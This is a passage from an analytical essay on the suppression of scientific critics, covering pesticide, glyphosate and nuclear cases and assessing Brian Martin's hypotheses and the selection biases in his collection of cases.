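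Reuber's defeat does not show that Hanna's charges were true, because the judges assumed, without deciding, that the letter contained at least one false statement. The majority also observed that Reuber had attacked the credibility of government scientists and had little reason to complain when they attacked his. He had not asked the newsletter for a correction or sent it a reply. That standard is reasonable for open debate, but Hanna's letter was a confidential one to an employee, and the industry was circulating it before Reuber had any chance to answer in public.

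### Tyrone Hayes and atrazine

Reuber never learned who had leaked the letter. More recent lawsuits have forced companies to hand over internal documents, which are better evidence of the companies' intentions. Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying the herbicide atrazine in the late 1990s with money from its manufacturer, now called Syngenta. He found signs that it disrupted the sexual development of frogs, broke with the company in 2000 and continued the research on his own.

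Rachel Aviv described Syngenta's response in *A Valuable Reputation*, a 2014 *New Yorker* article that drew on documents released in lawsuits over atrazine in drinking water. The company's public relations team had listed its goals, the first of which was to discredit Hayes. In 2005 Syngenta's communications manager noted possible methods, including investigating his funding and asking journals to retract his work.

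Syngenta also had scientific objections. Other researchers, some with company funding, did not reproduce Hayes's results, and in 2007 the EPA concluded that atrazine did not harm the sexual development of frogs. Hayes had also sent Syngenta's staff lewd and taunting emails, and in 2010 the company complained about them to Berkeley, where he kept his professorship. It is proper to complain to an employer about abusive emails, but the plans to discredit Hayes were at least five years old by then, so the 2010 emails cannot explain them.

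### The glyphosate documents

Documents from lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup reveal a different way to influence scientific opinion. Monsanto, which the German company Bayer bought in 2018, originally made Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. People with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, sued Monsanto, and the company's internal emails became public through the litigation in 2017.

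In one email, a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having company staff write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro the same way. That review, published in 2000, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. It was among the most cited 0.1 per cent of articles on glyphosate, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

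Ghostwriting makes independent support for a product look stronger than it is, and so makes the remaining critics look more isolated. It is not suppression, because it does not punish a dissenter.

The journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, retracted the review in November 2025. Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes had requested the retraction in July, after studying how often researchers and officials cited the review. The co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, objected that Monsanto employees appeared to have co-written it without being named and that it relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies. The authors may also have taken undisclosed payment from the company, according to Nestle's (2026) summary of his notice.

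Bayer replied that the review's acknowledgments had properly described Monsanto's involvement. The passage it quoted thanks company scientists for scientific support, discussions and help with exposure assessments, but does not mention writing. However, Williams's college had told *Science* in 2017 that it found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwritten papers.

In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, sixty-six scientists, including Borgert and Abdollahi, called for the journal to reverse the decision. They described the retraction as censorship because van den Berg had identified no scientific error. They argued that Monsanto could not have given Williams, Kroes and Munro its competitors' confidential studies, and that regulators who later saw those studies reached similar conclusions. They also accused another publisher,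 Springer Nature, of delaying their article after a journal had accepted it.

Their point about the science has some force, because removing a flawed review does not make glyphosate more dangerous, and van den Berg took no position on whether it causes cancer. But readers of a safety review also need to know who wrote it, whether or not its conclusions are right. Some of the supporting evidence is also less independent than it looks. Borgert and colleagues cite a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, who is one of the 66, and a 2016 paper by Williams. In 2018, three glyphosate papers with Williams among the authors needed corrections because they had not fully disclosed links to Monsanto.

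The US Supreme Court has since closed off the main type of Roundup lawsuit. On 25 June 2026 it ruled by seven votes to two, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, that people cannot sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the EPA has approved the label without one. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that federal pesticide law overrides such claims. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the decision left the plaintiff without a remedy, according to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. Fewer internal documents may now come out, since the Monsanto emails became public through suits of this kind.

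Plaintiffs have tried other arguments, such as defective design, but in October a St Louis jury rejected them in the first Roundup trial after the ruling, according to The Straits Times' *Bayer wins Roundup weedkiller cancer trial while awaiting settlement ruling*. On 20 November a Missouri judge approved a settlement under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion to people who have non-Hodgkin lymphoma and some who develop it later. Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer. The EPA has found no cancer risk of concern, but is reviewing the evidence again under pressure from campaigners and some scientists, according to WGCU's *Bayer reaches Roundup settlement that could cost the company billions* (2026).

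## Nuclear power since 1969: state agencies and their scientific critics

In nuclear power, the state often owned the industry, funded research on its hazards and employed its critics. A nuclear agency could therefore end a study or take away a scientist's staff on its own authority, whereas chemical companies usually had to complain to a critic's employer. Agencies also had to answer to legislators, so some of the official explanations survive in detail.

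### State control and the first protests

Nuclear power stations make electricity from the heat released when uranium atoms split. The technology grew out of the programmes that built the first atomic bombs, and Martin traces state control partly to that origin. Governments wanted to control materials that could be used in weapons, and the stations were too expensive and dangerous for most companies to build without guarantees. The state owned and ran them in nearly every country. Private companies had a large role only in the United States, where the government still regulated them, limited their liability for accidents and controlled uranium enrichment.

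Knowledge of the technology stayed with a small group for similar reasons. Martin points out in *Suppression Stories* that nuclear scientists owed their jobs and standing to nuclear programmes, and that most of those who took a public position supported nuclear power. Secrecy kept outsiders from learning much on their own. Martin (1986), in *Nuclear suppression*, gives the example of *The Progressive*, an American magazine that planned in 1979 to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government, supported by many leading scientists, obtained an order to stop publication, although the basic idea had already appeared in an encyclopaedia. Governments have an obvious reason to guard weapons designs, but the same secrecy made it easier to tell the public that only insiders could judge nuclear policy.

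In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975. In the NRC's official history of the earlier period, the historian J. Samuel Walker traces the first widespread doubts about nuclear power to a dispute over the warm water that power stations discharge into rivers and lakes. In January 1969, *Sports Illustrated* published a fierce attack on the AEC for ignoring the problem. Walker calls the article distorted and unfair, but it brought the dispute national attention. By the end of the 1960s, environmental groups were leading protests against many planned plants.

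These groups had few scientists on their side. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, they could not find a respectable technical basis for their fear that a plant might blow up and spread radioactivity over the surrounding area. At licensing hearings they had to argue about more mundane problems, such as the small amounts of radioactivity reactors release in normal operation. Two recognised experts at an AEC-funded laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, had already spoken out about these releases.

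### John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin

Gofman was a chemist and physician who had studied under Glenn Seaborg, later the AEC's chairman. In 1963 he became head of a new programme to study how fallout and other radiation affected people. It was based at the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons. Tamplin, a biophysicist and his former student, led one of the programme's groups.

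Their dispute with the AEC began when Tamplin defended it against the physicist Ernest Sternglass, who claimed in 1969 that fallout from weapons tests had killed very large numbers of infants. Tamplin calculated that Sternglass had overstated the effect at least a hundredfold, but his own estimates were still as high as 8,000 fetal and 4,000 infant deaths. John Totter, the head of the AEC's biology division, wanted Tamplin to publish the criticism of Sternglass in a magazine and send his own estimates to a technical journal, where expert referees would check them. Gofman called this a whitewash. Totter believed the estimates were wrong, and peer review is a normal request, but his plan would also have kept the alarming estimates away from the public. Tamplin refused, and the AEC did not try to stop the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from publishing them that December.

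By then Gofman and Tamplin had turned to nuclear power. Federal guidelines allowed the population an average dose of 0.17 rads a year (a rad is a unit of the energy that radiation deposits in the body). They calculated that if every American received this dose throughout life, it would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. They asked for a limit at least ten times lower.

AEC staff objected that Gofman and Tamplin had estimated the effects of low doses from those of high ones, although radiation probably does less harm when people receive it slowly. The staff added that the limits applied at the boundary of a plant, so the whole country could never receive anything close to them. One commissioner estimated that all the plants running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case a year. This figure was lower than Gofman and Tamplin's partly because it was based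 on what the plants would release rather than what the rules allowed.

Martin argues that Gofman posed a threat because he rejected the idea of a threshold, a dose below which radiation does no harm. But Walker points out that the AEC's regulations did not assume a threshold, and that Tamplin was wrong to say they did. Politicians may have believed in one anyway. In the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D* (1995), Gofman recalled a meeting with Chet Holifield, the chairman of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. According to Gofman, Holifield said the commissioners had told him that a hundred times the permitted dose would hurt nobody. He then warned Gofman that others had tried to harm the AEC's programme before, and said, "We got them, and we'll get you."

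The commissioners considered making scientists at AEC laboratories clear their public statements in advance. Seaborg argued against it, and they decided to let other scientists criticise Gofman and Tamplin instead. Livermore went further when its associate director, Roger Batzel, pressed Tamplin to change a paper for a scientific meeting in December 1969. Batzel was particularly worried about a passage calling for a halt to building new plants. Gofman later said that the edits had left little but prepositions and conjunctions. Walker considers this an exaggeration, since Tamplin still delivered a forceful paper, but calls the censorship indefensible.

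Gofman's language then became abusive. In March 1970 he said of AEC officials that there was "not a shred of honesty in any one of them". Livermore's director told him to either stop sending libellous letters or leave. AEC staff wrote a paper on the pros and cons of acting against the two men, and Seaborg again advised answering them in public.

In July the *Washington Post* reported that Livermore had transferred eleven of Tamplin's twelve staff. Martin puts the loss at twelve of thirteen. Batzel replied that the whole laboratory's budget had shrunk, that seven of the transfers were by mutual agreement and that three more people had been doing work that no longer deserved support. The AEC added that the transfers hardly affected Tamplin's work on radiation limits, which relied on published research. This was a reasonable point about his ability to keep criticising the limits, but it did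 not explain why his group was cut so much more than others.

Two Atomic Energy Commission officials investigated at Livermore and found no evidence of reprisal, according to the commission's minutes, *The 135th meeting of the Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine* (1970). Senator Edmund Muskie, who had invited Gofman and Tamplin to testify before his subcommittee, rejected the officials' report as biased and asked the American Association for the Advancement of Science to investigate.

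Walker concludes that the transfers were retaliatory in both intent and effect. He reasons that the cuts hit Tamplin disproportionately, and that the AEC became unhappy with Tamplin's work only after he began to talk about nuclear power. Walker's conclusion is more credible because he wrote for the AEC's successor and had little sympathy for the two scientists, whom he accuses of needlessly alarming the public. Gofman was the more abusive of the two, yet he lost only two of his twelve staff and did not regard that as a reprisal, which makes it hard to attribute the cuts to abusive behavior.

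The AEC's own regulatory staff were proposing even lower limits at the same time. Holifield's committee blocked their first attempt, but Walker records no penalty against them. This fits Martin's observation that nuclear organisations sometimes tolerated internal criticism but punished people who made it public. The comparison with Gofman and Tamplin is imperfect, since setting limits was the staff's job and the staff had not accused anyone of lying. In June 1971 the AEC proposed new design targets that would in effect cut the permitted dose a hundredfold. Walker thinks pressure from Gofman and Tamplin helped bring this about.

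Gofman kept his own research money until 1972. In his 1994 interview for the Department of Energy, he said the AEC had asked Livermore to withdraw the $250,000 a year he spent studying chromosomes. The laboratory refused at first, but the AEC threatened to cut the same sum from the laboratory's budget. Gofman failed to find another funder, closed the programme and returned to the University of California, Berkeley. This account rests on his memory of private conversations more than twenty years earlier, and he acknowledged that the AEC's inspector general had found no evidence of harassment. He also recalled two colleagues who came to his office in the evening to say they agreed with his calculations. When he asked for their help, they said his university post protected him but they would be ruined.

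### Thomas Mancuso and the Hanford workers

In the mid-1960s the AEC hired Thomas Mancuso, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, to study the health of workers exposed to low doses of radiation. Many of them worked at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State. Mancuso had not reported any results by 1974, when another researcher, Samuel Milham, found an excess of cancers among Hanford workers. Martin says that the AEC asked Mancuso to publish a rebuttal, and that he refused because it was too early to draw conclusions.

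The agency then arranged a review of Mancuso's study. Four of the six reviewers were favourable, and only one recommended ending his contract and moving the work to another school of public health. Officials nevertheless recommended ending the contract in 1976, citing only the two unfavourable reviews. Part of the study went to Battelle, a private contractor, where the reviewer who had recommended ending the contract directed it. That reviewer had previously worked for the AEC. The favourable reviews came to light only when Congress investigated.

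Congressional auditors at the GAO found evidence that the case was less plainly one of retaliation than these facts suggest. By the time the contract ended in 1977, the AEC's research work was passing to the new Department of Energy, which said that Mancuso was not producing publishable results. The GAO's *Review of the Department of Energy's Controversial Termination of a Research Contract* (1979) found that officials had long been dissatisfied with the study and had seriously considered replacing Mancuso years before anyone knew of Milham's findings. The auditors criticised the department for not replacing him sooner.

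This weakens any argument based on timing, and would give the agency a good defence under the "but-for" standard. But it leaves open why officials put up with a slow study for years and acted only after Mancuso had refused to help them answer Milham. The study was also bound to be somewhat slow, because cancers may appear decades after exposure. And the agency left out four of its six reviews, which it would not have needed to do if it had a sound case against Mancuso's work.

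*The Health Effects of Low-Dose Radiation on Atomic Workers* offers a harsher explanation, based on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the paper, officials doubted the study's design from the beginning but funded it to reassure employees that their exposure was safe, and control passed to the employer when it seemed that the study might show more cancers. If so, the agency was willing to accept a weak study as long as the results were likely to be comforting.

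The GAO thought the new contractors were not necessarily bad choices, but it saw an "image problem" in having companies that helped develop nuclear power study its safety. *Dead Reckoning* quotes a panel set up by a later energy secretary, which heard at every meeting that the department's research on workers' health still lacked credibility. The panel warned that an organisation can study itself only so far before it runs into conflicts of interest.

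### What later research found about low doses

Mancuso continued his analysis with the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart and the statistician George Kneale. They argued that low doses were considerably more dangerous than official estimates implied. A reviewer for the NRC (1978) raised many objections, including their use of Hanford workers who had died of other causes, rather than living workers, as the comparison group. Gilbert (1984), in *The Hanford Study*, also reviewed the limits of the data and called the group's conclusions controversial. She worked at the Hanford laboratory that Battelle ran for the Energy Department, so her employer had an interest in the answer, but the statistical objections have to be judged on their merits.

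Gofman and Tamplin's calculation has held up better than their critics expected. Their testimony led the government to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a review. In that review, completed in 1972, the academy estimated that if all Americans received 0.17 rads a year, between 3,000 and 15,000 more of them would die of cancer each year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin had first estimated 17,000 cases, which they later raised to 32,000. They had probably overestimated the risk, but the academy agreed that thousands would have died if people had actually received as much radiation as the old limit allowed. Nuclear plants released far less than that, so it did not follow that they were causing these deaths.

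Studies of workers have since given mixed results. *Nuclear shipyard worker study (1980–1988)* (Sponsler and Cameron, 2005) summarised research comparing 27,872 American shipyard workers who had received higher doses with 10,348 who had received lower ones and 32,510 who had received none. The research found few risks, though a study of that size could miss a small increase in cancer. INWORKS, a much larger study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, reported in 2023 that deaths from solid cancers rose by about half for every 100 rads. At that rate, seventy years at the old limit, a total of about 12 rads, would raise a person's risk of dying from a solid cancer by about 6 per cent.

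Experts still disagree about how to extend such results to very small doses. The National Academies count how cancer risk varies with dose, and whether a dose does less harm when received slowly, among the most contentious issues in the field. Wing, Richardson and Stewart criticise the bodies that set dose limits because they rely mainly on data from atomic bomb survivors instead of nuclear workers. This criticism was part of Stewart's original disagreement with the authorities, and INWORKS has given it some support.

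### Ross Hesketh and British plutonium

Ross Hesketh's case concerned nuclear weapons more than radiation. He had worked since 1959 as a physicist at the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state body that ran England's power stations. Reactors produce plutonium as they run, and in the early 1980s Hesketh warned that a proposed sale of it to the United States could help nuclear weapons spread. The board disciplined him for using his laboratory address and official notepaper in a letter to *The Times*. Melvin Reuber had made much the same mistake with his papers on malathion. In both cases the employer had a fair objection that did not depend on the critic's opinions.

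Hesketh then made the more damaging claim that plutonium from Britain's civil power stations had already gone to the American military. The government routinely denied this, and the board was also denying it at the public inquiry into its planned reactor at Sizewell. Martin reports that after Hesketh repeated the claim on BBC radio, a committee told him to bring his work into line. The board soon ordered him to move to another job, which he regarded as a demotion. He refused, and the board dismissed him in June 1983.

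The board said it had dismissed Hesketh for refusing the transfer, while he said it had dismissed him for embarrassing the industry. Both could be true, since the refusal gave the board a formal reason but did not explain why it wanted to move him. The sequence of events points to retaliation. However, Martin relied mainly on press reports and letters to magazines, and applying the double-standard test would require knowing whether the board had dismissed other physicists who refused to move.

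In 1980 Trevor Brown, a nuclear scientist and local councillor, criticised conditions at Britain's Aldermaston research establishment on the BBC. His employer gave him a severe reprimand for the "public expression of views on official matters", and he retired early the next year after it threatened to transfer him. The establishment was unusually open about why it reprimanded him because it had a rule against speaking out and needed no pretext.

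### The engineers who left General Electric

Most of the documented critics worked for governments or universities. In 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, three nuclear engineers at the reactor manufacturer General Electric, also criticised nuclear power in public. They resigned when they first spoke out, so the company never had to decide whether to punish them.

Martin suggests that the three engineers who resigned may have realised how vulnerable employees of private companies were. On this view, few engineers would even try to criticise nuclear power openly and keep their jobs. The resignations are consistent with this but do not prove it. The engineers may also have left because they no longer wanted to build a product they considered too dangerous, or because leaving together would attract more attention than staying. Whatever the reasons, a count of dismissals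 leaves out cases like theirs.

Richard Parks tried to stay in his job as an engineer on the clean-up of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor had partly melted down in 1979. According to Martin, Parks raised his concerns internally and was harassed. He then went public, and his employer suspended him the next day. The company also dismissed Larry King, a manager who had supported him.

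### Comparing countries

In a 1986 article, Martin collected nuclear cases from ten countries, with far more from the United States than from any other. He wrote it to publicise the treatment of Dhirendra Sharma, a science policy researcher at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. In 1983 Sharma published *India's Nuclear Estate*, accusing the country's nuclear establishment of waste, secrecy and corruption. That December the university suddenly moved him to its School of Languages, without the consultation its own rules required.

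The university gave no reason for penalising Sharma. His book was one possible reason, but he had also supported students in a dispute with the administration that year. Martin points out that other academics sided with the students just as openly and the university did not penalise them. However, they had more support from their departments, so the comparison does not fully establish that the book was the cause.

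The University of Bremen in West Germany tried for years to dismiss Jens Scheer, a nuclear physicist who took part in protests, on the ground that he belonged to a communist party. Many people believed the real reason was his opposition to nuclear power. West German law restricted the employment of communists in public jobs, so the university could have dismissed him without mentioning nuclear power.

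The Soviet Union had a large nuclear programme but few documented cases of suppression. The government concealed a serious nuclear accident at Kyshtym in 1957 and did not allow a protest movement or a free press. An engineer with doubts therefore had no campaigners to support and no newspaper to talk to, and nobody would report any punishment by a manager. Australia had few cases because it had no nuclear power stations. Martin found no prominent Australian scientist whose career had suffered specifically because of opposition to nuclear power.

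Martin attributes the American total partly to the size of the country's industry but mainly to the openness of its institutions. Cases that officials could hide elsewhere might come out in the United States through Congress, the courts or released files. In 1965, for example, Edward Weiss of the Bureau of Radiological Health found more leukaemia among people in Utah who had been downwind of weapons tests. The AEC suppressed his report, and internal documents that became public in 1979 showed that the commissioners had worried about its effect on the nuclear programme. Such a case would go uncounted in a country that kept the documents secret, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to which country treated its critics worst.

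Martin's own position also affected the list. As he explains in *Suppression Stories*, he was a prominent campaigner against uranium mining and nuclear power, and gathered many of the cases from press cuttings, anti-nuclear magazines and correspondence with critics. He could check only a few directly. He acknowledges in his article that some may turn out to have other explanations, and the GAO's findings on Mancuso show that this warning was necessary.

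### Procedures for disagreement at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC did not inherit the AEC's task of promoting nuclear power, but it too soon faced internal dissent. Robert Pollard, an NRC engineer, believed the agency was compromising on reactor safety. When he could not persuade his superiors, he went on national television and then resigned. According to Martin, Pollard said the agency discouraged dissent through pressures that included threats to people's jobs. Martin does not give the agency's reply.

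The NRC later introduced formal procedures so that its staff could disagree without going to the press. Under its non-concurrence process, an employee who had to approve a draft document could refuse and attach written reasons, and managers had to respond in writing before issuing it. An employee who objected to a decision already in force could file a differing professional opinion. A panel then reviewed the objection, with one member chosen from a list the employee had proposed.

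Such a record would have settled some of the arguments in the earlier cases, because it fixes the date of a warning and shows which managers knew about it. It would also have given Tamplin a way to challenge Batzel's edits. But under these procedures employees still depend on managers for appraisals and promotions, so someone with a good technical objection may decide not to file it.

The NRC's procedures also do not cover the contractors that clean up old weapons sites such as Hanford for the Energy Department. Federal law protects many of their workers, but in 2016 government auditors reported that the department had for decades ignored illegal reprisals by its contractors. According to Weapons Complex Monitor's *DOE Looked the Other Way as Contractors Bullied Whistleblowers, GAO Report Says* (2016), contractors on major projects had intimidated or fired employees who raised safety concerns.

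## The explanation of 1986 and 1999: expertise monopoly and public challenge

Dentists' organisations, chemical companies and nuclear agencies had different interests, but they all relied on experts to defend their policies and faced scientists who disagreed in public. Martin (1999), in *Suppression of dissent in science*, based his explanation on that similarity. He offered the explanation as a hypothesis and called for studies to test it.

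### Why a few defectors matter

Groups with more wealth, power or status benefit when others accept their position as legitimate. Expert agreement helps them gain this acceptance because many people believe that scientific knowledge gets its authority from nature. If all the experts say that bridges are well designed, officials can dismiss objectors as uninformed. The experts may also be right, and Martin's examples of such agreement include continental drift and the benefits of vaccination.

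A single dissenter can weaken legitimacy of this kind. If 100 engineers vouch for a dam and one of them later announces that it may fail, newspapers can report that engineers disagree, and residents who oppose the dam can quote an engineer, even though the other 99 still support it. The builder would gain far more from silencing that critic than from finding ten more supporters.

In his 1986 article on nuclear power, Martin argued that the real offence was taking criticism to the public, because outsiders might then demand a say in decisions that managers and professionals regarded as their own. John Taylor, a chemist in the British nuclear industry, wrote critical reports in 1979 and 1980 on the storage of spent fuel and on radioactive contamination of workers' clothing. British Nuclear Fuels rejected the reports, and transferred him after he threatened to make his evidence public.

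Other cases in the same article fit less well. Managers at a West German plant reduced the responsibilities of Hans Walter Krause, a mechanical engineer, after he refused to sign their petition supporting nuclear power. Morris Rosen, a branch chief at the US Atomic Energy Commission, submitted criticisms of reactor safety standards in 1971, and the commission moved him to an advisory post the following January. Martin mentions no public statement by either man. These two cases don't refute Martin, because he claimed only that organisations can sometimes tolerate in-house criticism.

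### The two hypotheses

Martin suggested two explanations for the shortage of cases from the car industry, and thought that both might be true.

One explanation is that suppression is more common and more visible when a group has a near monopoly on scientific credibility and a social movement challenges it. The movement makes a dissenting expert more dangerous to the group, because campaigners can use what the expert says, and so gives the group more reason to punish the expert. It also provides a sympathetic audience, which encourages others to speak and leaves the group with more critics to punish. Martin reasoned that the car industry had few cases because no "anti-car movement" existed on the scale of the campaigns against pesticides or nuclear power.

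The alternative explanation is that suppression is more common where a group's power depends more on technical expertise. Most industries have technical disputes, but these do not always decide whether the public accepts the product. The main arguments about nuclear power concerned matters such as reactor accidents and radioactive waste, which most people cannot judge for themselves. Cars are familiar, and many people outside the industry understand them. Martin found a clue in the insults used in these disputes. Supporters of pesticides, fluoridation and nuclear power called their opponents unscientific, whereas critics of the car industry were more likely to be accused of threatening prosperity or being "unAmerican".

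Both explanations predict few cases of suppression over cars, so cars don't help in choosing between them. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison because they provoked large protest movements, as nuclear power did, yet Martin saw less evidence that scientists who criticised them had suffered for it. The two conditions alone do not explain that difference. Dependence on expertise might explain it, because the argument over weapons was largely about morality and military strategy, and defenders of the weapons tended to call their critics communists or traitors.

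But Martin's own 1986 article weakens this contrast. It describes how the heads of the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories used their supposed monopoly of expert knowledge to hinder negotiations for a nuclear test ban, so technical authority evidently mattered in that debate too. Livermore also penalized one of its physicists, Hugh DeWitt, after he testified for *The Progressive*, the magazine that wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Military secrecy may have hidden other cases.

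The comparison with cars has a different problem, which is that it is unclear whether the industry faced public challenge. In the 1960s General Motors had Ralph Nader spied on after he exposed dangerous car designs, and a consumer movement formed around such complaints. Few people wanted to abolish cars, but many wanted safer ones. If that counts as public challenge, the industry met at least one of the two conditions and should have produced more cases than Martin found, unless the cases existed but stayed hidden, as later evidence from car companies may help to show. If it does not count, the car industry does not contradict the theory. Anyone testing the theory therefore has to decide how much outside pressure counts as public challenge before looking at how the dissenters fared.

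Neither hypothesis predicts what will happen to a particular person. Martin stresses that chance and personality play a large part, since managers may harass one dissenter and ignore another, or lose their temper on a bad day. Their power lets them punish critics, but they may choose not to. The hypotheses are about how often suppression happens, so testing them means counting cases.

### Why few cases come from inside companies

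Most of the dissenters in Martin's collection worked for universities or governments. He thinks few were company scientists because they fear dismissal, and because people who join an industry tend to sympathise with it and then absorb its outlook. University staff have more protection, and their colleagues are more likely to see public comment as legitimate.

Martin illustrates the point with Melvin Reuber, the pathologist whose research helped get several pesticides banned. If Reuber had worked for a chemical company, the company would probably not have funded those studies or let him publish them. If he had kept finding unwelcome results, it would have ended his career before he became prominent, and outsiders would have had no case to document.

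The evidence is therefore best where employers had the least control over their scientists. Fear may also have kept some critics out of the record. Martin cites a 1995 survey by Wilson and Barnes that asked 70 senior Australian environmental scientists whether speaking out might damage a scientist's career or funding. More than half said yes and fewer than one in five said no. They may have overestimated the risk, but believing in it can be enough to keep people quiet.

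Contracts can also hide a dispute after it has begun. Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, point out that people who settle a lawsuit often have to promise not to reveal the terms, and sometimes not to discuss the case at all. Some of them want privacy as much as the company does. Either way, an engineer who is dismissed for giving a warning and settles on such terms drops out of the record.

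The theory also applies differently to companies than to universities. When a critic works for the company, the company is both the threatened interest group and the employer, so it can act without persuading anyone else. Public challenge may then have less influence on whether the company punishes its critics than on whether outsiders find out.

### What a count of cases measures

Martin's main hypothesis is that suppression is "more common and visible" under the two conditions. These are separate claims, and a simple model shows how far apart they can be:

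visible cases = worried experts × share who speak publicly × share of those punished × share of punishments that become known

The numbers below are invented. They describe two industries that each employ 1,000 experts who are worried about safety.

| | Industry without a protest movement | Industry with a protest movement |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who speak publicly | 0.01 (10 people) | 0.05 (50 people) |
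| Share of those punished | 0.5 (5 people) | 0.2 (10 people) |
| Share of punishments that become known | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Visible cases | 0.5 | 6 |

In the industry with a movement, an expert who speaks out has a one-in-five chance of being punished, compared with one in two in the quiet industry. But five times as many experts speak out where there is a movement, and a punishment there is six times as likely to become known. Someone collecting cases would therefore find twelve times as many in that industry, and might wrongly conclude that its managers were far less tolerant.

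The industry with a movement punishes ten people and the other punishes five, so Martin's hypothesis that suppression is "more common" in the first is correct if it refers to the number of punishments. It is wrong if it refers to each critic's risk of being punished, which is what matters to an engineer deciding whether to speak.

Martin's arguments point to opposite conclusions about that risk. In 1999 he argued that a movement gives the organisation more incentive to punish. In 1986 he wrote that fear of bad publicity undoubtedly holds employers back, and a movement makes bad publicity more likely. Both effects are plausible, and a list of known cases cannot show which is stronger.

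The four factors also affect one another, so an employer that punishes dissent more harshly can have fewer visible cases. If managers in the quiet industry punished 90 per cent of those who spoke, others would hear about it, and perhaps only one expert in 1,000 would speak. That would produce 0.09 visible cases (1,000 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.1).

Real values for these factors are hard to find, but Martin (1997) roughly estimated the last one in *Suppression*, a chapter of his book *Suppression Stories*. He thought it plausible that for every prominent case there were tens or hundreds that nobody publicised, so fewer than one in ten would have become known. He based this largely on letters that other people had written to Clyde Manwell, the Adelaide zoologist whose university tried to dismiss him. Martin had seen only a few of these letters because Manwell kept most of them confidential.

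### How Martin found his cases

Martin learned of his cases through a network of environmentalists. In 1978 Manwell wrote to him after reading one of his articles in *The Ecologist*, a British environmental magazine. A doctoral student gave Martin an article by Peter Springell, a scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. CSIRO had refused to let Springell submit his environmental papers as its employee, although the head of his division had published a paper on consciousness under CSIRO's name.

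Martin then sent a draft about these and other cases to people he thought might comment. One of them, the philosopher Val Routley, replied that she and Richard Routley had been pressed by their university to revise a book on forestry to suit the head of its forestry department. She also referred Martin to a zoologist who had criticised Victoria's Forests Commission. The commission's chairman had sent the zoologist's university ten letters of complaint by courier, but the university defended him. By May 1980 Martin had ten cases.

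This is a good way to find people who would never answer an advertisement, but it creates a problem for Martin's theory. Environmental campaigners are more likely to know about scientists who have helped their campaigns than about an engineer whom a car company quietly dismissed. A collection made this way will contain more cases from industries that face a protest movement, even if suppression is equally common everywhere. The link between movements and suppression could therefore come partly from the way he searched.

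Martin himself describes another selection effect. He seldom came across cases without strong signs of suppression, because few people dispute an employer's action when there is a good official reason for it. An engineer dismissed partly for a warning and partly for bad work would probably not appear in his files.

Martin's own career included an unclear case. In 1976 he was a research assistant at an environmental research centre in Canberra, and was also active in Friends of the Earth and the campaign against uranium mining. The centre did not renew his one-year contract, but it kept another assistant hired at the same time on similar terms. Martin suspected that his activism had played a part, but he acknowledged that his colleague had done more of the work their supervisor wanted, and concluded that the evidence could not settle the matter. He applied the double-standard test carefully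 here, though he added that the experience had primed him to recognise suppression elsewhere.

### Whether a neutral study is possible

Martin answers the charge of bias by arguing that nobody can study a live controversy from outside it. In *Captives of Controversy*, Scott, Richards and Martin (1990) based this argument on their own research, in which each had tried to analyse both sides of a dispute in the same way. In each case the side with less scientific standing welcomed the work, and the other side regarded it as hostile. Even-handed treatment favoured the weaker side by giving it more credibility than it usually received.

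Martin's study of fluoridation shows how this affected his evidence. He wrote to 51 people in 11 countries and received 36 replies. Supporters and opponents replied at similar rates, but several opponents then sent him large amounts of material and no supporter did. He interviewed 11 leading supporters and 6 leading opponents in Australia, and sent all of them a draft paper. Five opponents commented on it. Only two supporters replied, and neither wanted any involvement with it. All three opponents he approached commented on his finished book manuscript, but only four of twelve supporters did. One Australian supporter, Elsdon Storey, had already told Martin that he knew what the study would conclude, because he had seen a report of Martin's talk on suppression.

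Scientists who refuse to talk to a researcher are partly responsible if the result leaves out their side. Declaring a commitment is better than hiding one. Martin observes in *Captivity and Commitment* that most scholars who study science are highly committed to causes, methods or careers, but that formally admitting it is unpopular.

Still, Martin needs to show that every way of choosing cases is equally biased, and his argument shows only that both sides will use a study and that one side may refuse to cooperate. A researcher with strong opinions could list all the scientists who testified at a set of public hearings, before knowing what happened to any of them, and then follow their careers. The list would include critics whom nobody attacked and supporters who lost their jobs for ordinary reasons. Martin called for systematic research on dissent in the car industry and the nuclear weapons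 establishment in his 1999 paper, so he did not think the difficulty made better evidence impossible.

### The dispute over vaccination

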